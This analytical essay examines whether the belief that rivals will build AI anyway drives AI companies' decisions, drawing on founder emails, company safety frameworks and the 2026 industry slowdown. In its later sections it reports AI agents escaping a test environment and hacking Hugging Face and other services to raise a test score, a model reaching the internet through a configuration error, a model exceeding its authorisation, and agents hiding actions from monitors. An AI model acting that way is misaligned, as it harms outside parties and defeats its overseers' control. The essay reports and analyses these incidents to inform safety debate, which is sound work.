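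Many things can also remain undiscovered even when duplicate discoveries are frequent. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, explained this by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples get one hand, 184 get two, 61 get three and 368 get none. In this model, pairs are three times as common as triplets. Merton had 179 pairs and 51 triplets, or 3.5 to one, which is fairly close.

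The untouched apples stay on the tree, so someone may pick them later. Merton also had eleven cases with six or more discoverers, where Price's model would predict fewer than one, so some apples must be much easier to reach, or more attractive, than others. If an average of five people reach for each apple instead of one, the share that nobody touches falls from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent. By this reasoning, a capability that five strong AI companies are independently trying to build would very likely arrive. But the model assumes that people reach independently, whereas AI companies watch one another and could agree not to build the capability.

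Having an idea also costs much less than building a machine. Soon after the discovery of fission, physicists in at least five countries saw that a bomb might be possible, so the idea was about as inevitable as an idea can be. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, built one during the war, and in 1944 the work took 0.4 per cent of US national income. Ogburn and Thomas's list consists mostly of things that one person or a small group could discover. But someone has to decide to pay for an atomic bomb or a very large AI system, and others can influence that decision.

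A more basic flaw is that the lists contain only things that people made. Suppose people could have developed a hundred technologies but developed only sixty, fifty of them more than once. A historian who looked at the sixty would find that 83 per cent had several inventors, and might conclude that invention is nearly inevitable, even though forty of the hundred were never developed. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that technological restraint has been more common than people think, partly because abandoned projects leave fewer traces than finished ones. Governments often keep cancelled weapons secret, and historians rarely write about products that no company tried to sell.

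Counting the technologies that people have chosen not to build is hard, and the count can easily come out too high. Most imaginable things go unbuilt because they would be useless, impossible or too expensive, which isn't restraint. Katja Grace has therefore looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to develop but resisted anyway. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists candidates including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people, though she is unsure about some of them. Nuclear power is hard to classify because public opposition and high costs both held it back in several countries, and the opposition was one reason the costs were so high.

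Restraint is easier to count with nuclear weapons, because we know roughly which countries could have built them. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. Sweden, South Korea and Brazil, among others, explored or began work towards a bomb and gave it up, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Alliances, pressure from the great powers and a treaty all made it easier for these countries to hold back. Their restraint refutes the assumption that every country able to build a powerful weapon will do so once its rivals have it. It doesn't refute the less common claim that somebody would have built the bomb, because other countries still have it.

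One of Grace's medical examples is a more direct test of whether someone else will always step in. Infections with group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat, kill roughly half a million people a year. In 1979, after some children in an early vaccine trial developed rheumatic fever, American regulators banned vaccines made from the bacterium, and they did not lift the ban until the mid-2000s. Other countries were free to develop a vaccine, which could have saved many lives, but in more than 25 years nobody else produced one. The American ban was not the only obstacle, since the science was difficult and the patients were mostly poor.

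## What AI developers have said and written into their rules

OpenAI began with an argument from inevitability. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and appear in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a selection from court records by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails.

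Altman's email gives a short version of the better-hands argument, that AI will arrive some day, so someone should beat Google to it. He reaches this conclusion without considering how long AI would take if nobody tried to beat Google, whether Google would move faster once it had a rival, or whether AI could be delayed rather than stopped.

Altman wrote this privately, more than six months before OpenAI announced its existence, so it's hard to dismiss as an excuse he made up afterwards. That makes it better evidence of how the belief affects decisions than anything a company publishes once it has staff and investors. But he was also pitching a project to Musk, who was rich and feared Google. In 2016, according to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if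 DeepMind won. Altman's email also proposed "startup-like compensation" for the people working on the project if it succeeded, so the hope of a reward, like his argument, came before the decision.

The early plans included some restraint. In May, Altman said the project would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. A month later he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. He would then release it with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. The delay may have had a good reason, since governments might listen more closely to someone building the technology. But it meant the founders added a competitor before trying to find out whether governments could slow the existing ones.

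Altman described a firmer safeguard in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". As he described it, the rule had no exception for what rivals might be doing, but it applied only to release, so the laboratory could still build the technology.

### Whose hands are better

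By 2017 the founders were applying their argument about Google to one another. In September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk and Altman during negotiations over turning the laboratory into a company. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. But the structure under discussion could have given Musk sole control of AGI. He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they no longer believed him.

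They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their own decisions, and said this was why they hadn't objected earlier to the terms on control.

These remarks are unusually good evidence about motives, because the writers had nothing obvious to gain from making them. They sincerely feared what a rival would do with AGI, but they also wanted money and position, and they said the money had made them less careful about who would control the result. The emails can't show how much each motive mattered, because all the motives favoured building and nobody had to choose between them.

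The better-hands argument also increased the need for money, because a laboratory trying to build AGI before Google needs resources on Google's scale, whereas one that only wants to study AI can stay small. OpenAI (2024) says its founders came to realise that building AGI would take far more resources than they had first imagined. As a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

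In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

Under this promise, someone else's imminent success is a reason to stop. That follows from the better-hands argument if the argument is sincere, because a founder who only wants careful people to build AGI should be glad if other careful people build it first. In practice the promise is a weak restraint, since OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to succeeding. It has kept competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both say they take safety seriously, so it has evidently not judged that either meets the condition. Founders of AI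 companies tend to think their rivals are less trustworthy than they are, so others in OpenAI's position would probably judge the same way.

### How OpenAI's ambition worried Microsoft

The public parts of Microsoft's best-known document from this period contain no argument about inevitability. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, with most of its text blacked out. According to Confino (2024), the exchange ultimately started Microsoft's investment in AI.

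Scott at first dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, because they seemed to be competing to win games most impressively. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. In Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), he explains that Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model, even though Google had published the design. Google had already had the model for at least six months, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. One measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott wrote that he was "very, very worried" and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

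Scott had an ordinary competitive fear of losing to Google in search and email, which didn't depend on believing that someone would build a dangerous system regardless. Nadella replied that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this", which suggests that he already wanted to. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

The email also shows a drawback that Altman had left out in 2015, when he wanted a new laboratory because he feared Google. Four years later, Scott named that laboratory among the three whose ambition had made him take the field seriously, and Microsoft joined the race with far more money than OpenAI had ever had. Google's lead worried Scott more than OpenAI's did, so Microsoft might well have invested heavily anyway. Still, OpenAI had added a competitor to the race without replacing Google, and then helped to bring in another.

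### Anthropic's reasons for building

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. He has since called for the industry to slow down, but he still defends the decision to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he was long troubled by the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the danger depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do, unlike the odds on dice, which are fixed. The question was therefore how to build AI as well as whether to. He adds that how it is built matters enormously when a sizable number of parties can build powerful AI.

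When there are many capable developers, each one's methods matter because any of them could cause a disaster, and one company's refusal to build is less likely to prevent anything. But this isn't enough to support Amodei's argument, because Anthropic's own care protects people only from Anthropic's systems, and nobody would need that protection if Anthropic had never built them. To justify adding another developer, Anthropic has to make the others more careful too, or make useful discoveries about safety that it could not have made without building such systems.

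Amodei thinks Anthropic makes other AI companies more careful, through what it calls a race to the top. For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as running a race to the top on safety, and so encourages others to do both. If Anthropic's safety practices are still woefully inadequate, as he believes, that isn't a good trade. He adds that Amodei admits a company can lead a race to the top from second place. This concession matters because a company that can improve its rivals' conduct from second place has much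 less need to be first.

Amodei's essay is weaker evidence of motive than the emails, because he was recalling decisions from about a decade earlier and Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

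### How a competitor clause works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version of its safety policy dated 15 April 2025, sets requirements for systems that could help to cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A system has High capability if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A system has Critical capability if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

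The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower these requirements in the following steps:

1. Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. It judges that requiring less of itself would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
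5. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards but does not require it to, whatever its rivals do. It applies only to the type of capability for which the rival's safeguards are inadequate. If a rival carelessly released a system that can help with biological weapons, the clause would not allow OpenAI to relax its protection against cyberattacks.

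OpenAI reasons that such a rival raises the risk everyone already faces and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. This applies the replacement argument to precautions. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from another company's system, OpenAI achieves little by refusing to provide them.

The reasoning is sound only if one system can replace the other. It may hold for a determined attacker who will try every system on the market. It is weaker for someone who uses whatever is already on his phone, or when the rival's system is less capable or blocked in his country. It hardly works for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. A second uncontrolled system doesn't replace the first, so Gan models each company's system in the AI race as a separate source of danger. The clause covers all of these harms, and OpenAI has to distinguish between them when it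 judges the overall risk.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. OpenAI had anticipated the complaint that the clause could lead to "a race to the bottom on safety", and included the requirement to stay safer than the rival to avoid one. It didn't hide the clause, and repeated most of the conditions in the announcement published with the framework.

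A less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more than the competitor clause. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether each system's safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the risk already coming from other companies' systems. The competitor clause's special conditions don't apply to this step, so OpenAI could take a rival's carelessness into account when it first decides how much protection is enough, without announcing that it has lowered a requirement.

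Companies can also loosen their rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying that many of these risks needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this the big change he was definitely not okay with. If OpenAI had blamed competitors, the change would look like a result of the belief in inevitability.

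### When each company takes the others as its baseline

Marginal risk is the extra risk that one system adds to what already exists, so it depends on the baseline used for comparison. A company can make its system's marginal risk look small by choosing a baseline that is already dangerous. The title of Alaga and Chen's 2025 paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, refers to this problem.

Suppose three companies have similar systems, and the yearly chance of a disaster depends on how many of them lack safeguards. The figures are invented.

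| Systems without safeguards | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 5.5% |
| Three | 6% |

The first company to drop its safeguards adds four percentage points to the risk, bringing it to 5 per cent. The second takes that 5 per cent as its baseline, finds that dropping its own safeguards would add only half a point, and drops them. The third makes the same calculation and does the same. Each company, including the first, can now truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would lower the risk by only half a point. But if all three restored them, the risk would fall by five points.

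Each company's calculation is correct, as it is for the gunmen who each fire a bullet that would have killed on its own. But the companies make the wrong comparison. If they compared themselves with a world where all three had safeguards, none could call its contribution small without explaining why the other two didn't count.

OpenAI's framework uses both a fixed baseline and a changing one. To decide whether a system is dangerous enough to count as High in biology, OpenAI compares the help it gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. That baseline stays the same even if many careless systems appear later. The baseline in the competitor clause changes with what rivals do.

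The requirement to remain more protective than the rival should stop OpenAI from dropping its safeguards altogether, but it depends on knowing how good the rival's safeguards are. Suppose three companies each block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and each believes the others block ten points less than they do. This is an easy mistake to make, because safeguards usually get into the news only when they fail. If each company then settles five points above its estimate of the others, all three drop to 85 per cent. If they keep making the same mistake, they drop to 80 in the next round and reach 60 after six rounds. Throughout, each thinks it is the most careful of the three. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation would prevent this if companies could see enough of one another's work to meet it.

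In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach because its own agents had broken into another company and its own next model might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. It said that monitoring its models more closely required computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored, and it did not make the extra monitoring conditional on rivals doing the same. In November *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's current precautions, from containing models during research to guarding against misuse after release.

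### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's by committing the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this commitment.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on several developers and no single one can keep it low. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

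The policy also says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic changed its rule because of what it expected rivals to do. The documents contain no clearer case of a belief about others weakening a written commitment to restraint. The belief may not have been the only cause, because the old pledge could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money whether or not a pause would have made anyone safer.

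Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such a system make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, full records of its internal development and published reports on the risks. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

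Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
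| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy's list, but it follows from the other three and describes the situation people usually have in mind when they talk about a race.

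This is roughly how a sensible player would behave in an assurance game. A rival that hopes to win by being careless gains less from such a promise than from an unconditional promise to pause, because the company stops pausing if others continue.

However, the standard of proof favours building. If "clear evidence" means being 95 per cent sure that no rival is close, Anthropic makes no promise when the chance that one is close is between 5 and 40 per cent, even though holding back would still be the better choice with the payoffs used earlier. Groves demanded similar certainty about the German bomb. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

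The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, which depends on rivals following Anthropic's example. The argument against pausing alone assumes that they would carry on. Both assumptions could be true, because rivals gain recruits and customers by copying a popular safeguard but lose revenue by copying a pause. In that case, they would be most likely to follow Anthropic on cheap precautions and least likely to follow it on the expensive ones that a serious danger might require.

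Reactions were mostly critical. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI described its initial reaction as rather negative, but pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protections and had added new duties to report on risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments by any AI company worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. The effect on other companies may be the most serious harm of the change. A company known for caution had announced that it would not promise to stop alone, which gave every rival that heard this more reason to expect a race.

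Anthropic has since partly reversed course. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, as part of changes it described as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, from July 2026, says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. In November it delayed its next model although no rule required it to, so readers can't fully predict the company's actions from its written policy.

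In the July version, Anthropic also sets conditions on using the argument that others are dangerous anyway. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". By writing "unavoidably", Anthropic puts the inevitability belief into its rules and assumes what it would need to show. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the explicit consent of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, it must report how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

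These rules make it harder to use the excuse unnoticed. After their experiments with groups, Falk and colleagues similarly advised making particular people answerable for particular decisions. But neither the board nor the trust is independent of Anthropic's fortunes, and both will have to rely largely on the company's own account of its rivals.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind added a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry that would make society safer only if all relevant developers adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This is looser than the clause OpenAI adopted two months later, because it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to announcing a change or to keeping its protections stronger than the weakest rival's.

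Meta's framework, from the same month, includes the comparison in its definition of danger. It reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, and Meta says it will stop developing such a model if it cannot reduce the risk. If another company's system already enables the same attack, Meta's model may no longer do so uniquely, so a rival's release could change how Meta classifies its own system without Meta invoking an exception.

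Within about a year, four leading developers had policies under which a competitor's conduct could affect how much care they required of themselves. They may have reached the same conclusion independently because they faced the same problem, but they also read one another's rules. OpenAI says in its framework that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that two of its types of safety report parallel Anthropic's. Companies can copy exceptions from one another in the same way.

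### What the people doing the work believe

Emails and policies show how a few executives reason, and Hinton's remark about "the normal excuse" suggests that researchers reason the same way. This evidence doesn't show how common the belief is among the thousands of people who work for these companies. The survey of researchers that the AI Now Institute cites doesn't measure this either, because it was about the prospects of existing methods, and someone can expect AGI soon and still think governments could prevent it.

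Polls on whether the public wants AI development to slow down have a different limitation, since people can want a pause and think it impossible. To measure what developers believe, researchers would have to ask them how much later a capability would arrive if their employer stopped working on it, and whether they thought rivals would then slow down or speed up. Researchers would also have to ask what developers would do if they learned that those rivals had stopped, which would help show whether the belief affects their decisions or is only an excuse for them.

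## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026

Several leading AI companies slowed part of their work in the second half of 2026. This offers a partial test of the belief that if one company holds back, someone else will build the same systems at about the same time. If that is true, the companies' rivals should have carried on as before. In a better test, one company would stop for many months, for a reason that did not apply to its rivals, and tell them at once, and we would know what those rivals had been planning.

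### A request for brakes

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The industry calls its most capable systems the frontier, and pacing means slowing their development enough for safety work to keep up. The signatories, who included Amodei, believed that companies were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down in case it became necessary, but did not call for a pause.

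The signatories also explained that they needed help because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). This is close to the belief that someone else will build it anyway, but the signatories also thought that governments could change what everyone did.

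Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' statement fits an assurance game equally well, because they didn't say whether a company that trusted its rivals to hold back would do the same without enforcement.

### Pauses that followed break-ins

By then OpenAI had stopped some of its work. In July its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

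OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored this access one project at a time. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Meanwhile, smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

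Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This counts as restraint because OpenAI gave something up, but much of it was also repair work. A developer whose system attacks other companies during training can expect lawsuits and angry customers, so it would have good reason to fix the problem first even if it were certain that its rivals would press on.

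The two companies slowed down within weeks of each other. Each had its own break-ins to deal with, which is enough to explain both pauses without assuming that one company followed the other.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Pressure to slow down increased in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon kill everyone. On 12 September, the head of Anthropic published an essay.

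In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

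Amodei had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that current models are capable enough to make the extra time useful. He thought another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps:

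1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company easier to check but doesn't necessarily slow it down. Amodei thought that some forms of the second step would need government support because of legal obstacles. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. So Anthropic acted alone on the less demanding step and waited for others on the more demanding one. It had reasoned the same way in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause alone.

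Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, so the essay probably didn't create OpenAI's interest in slowing down. But OpenAI's promise mirrored Anthropic's so closely that it is the best example from these months of one company's restraint influencing another's.

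The other replies were less concrete. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not endorse any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

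Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in, but wrote that they were not giving the full access they had both promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators can still find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported in October that a trial review of OpenAI had found that agents could keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

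### A second pause and a withheld model

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, testing and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, so it could find and close the gaps. The agents found several ways to reach the internet, as well as a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

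OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI waited until it had made its repairs, and there is no sign that it was also waiting for a rival to stop.

Rivals also had little chance to respond. OpenAI had disclosed the pause by 25 September, about six days before it ended, but did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A competitor relying on these announcements could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, slow news of a stop can keep two firms racing even though both would prefer to stop. News of OpenAI's pause came fairly quickly, but the pause was so short that this hardly mattered.

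OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of pacing and said that its new safety requirements slow its releases. But the decision also made commercial sense, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

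On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such steps would help companies check one another but would not oblige any of them to slow down, and Gan's model of the AI race implies that they wouldn't lead companies to do so.

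### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model is the best example of restraint from these months. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were still not good enough. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay.

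Anthropic wanted to use the delay to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Most of those already moved came from the teams that make models more capable or run them. Small-scale research continued.

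| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Incident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Work with its most capable models that involved tools | 11 days | Model reached the internet |
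| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. But six weeks is much less than the year or two he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

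Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Safety research can start immediately if Anthropic considers the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how much competition may be shortening Anthropic's wait. If Amodei thinks the longer wait is right, and Anthropic would adopt it if its rivals had to, then Anthropic is waiting at least 46 days less because they don't have to. The comparison is imperfect, because calling for a law requires little of a company until the law passes, and Anthropic may want to see how the shorter wait works first.

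Amodei also has reasons for continuing that would remain if every rival stopped. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues partly that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also cites its benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his case for building AI depends on what others will do.

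### What rivals did in the meantime

Companies kept releasing models throughout these months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager spoke in September of early signs that AI was improving itself.

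Google's releases do not confirm that others go ahead regardless. Its last release in the series came 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, so it cannot have been a response to the announcement. Companies also usually do most of the work on a model long before they launch it. The releases show that Google did not stop, but they do not show whether it would have slowed down or sped up if it had seen a rival stop for six months.

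We also can't tell from the releases whether the pauses delayed anything. A company that pauses one kind of training for two weeks can catch up on other work and may lose less than two weeks overall. To measure any delay, we would need the companies' pre-pause schedules, which they have not published.

The pauses count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to hold back alone. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted in mid-September that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running. OpenAI paused within days, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without any promise that its rivals would do the same. Both companies gave up some time even though they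 believed that others would carry on.

Ma was closer to the truth about long delays. No company gave up more than a few weeks of major training without help from a government or an agreement with rivals. That fits the view that companies show some restraint, but only a limited amount, when they expect others to continue. The same pattern would appear if the companies had needed only a few weeks to fix what was wrong, so we can't tell from the pauses which explanation is right.

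The calls to slow down may also have been self-interested. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the current leaders keep newcomers out. That could explain why a leading company would want regulation, but it doesn't explain well why the company would delay its own model while Google continued to release new ones.

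### The argument about China

In Washington, most opponents of slowing down pointed to what China would do. Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the companies to be accountable for what they created, but agreed that the country had to stay ahead.

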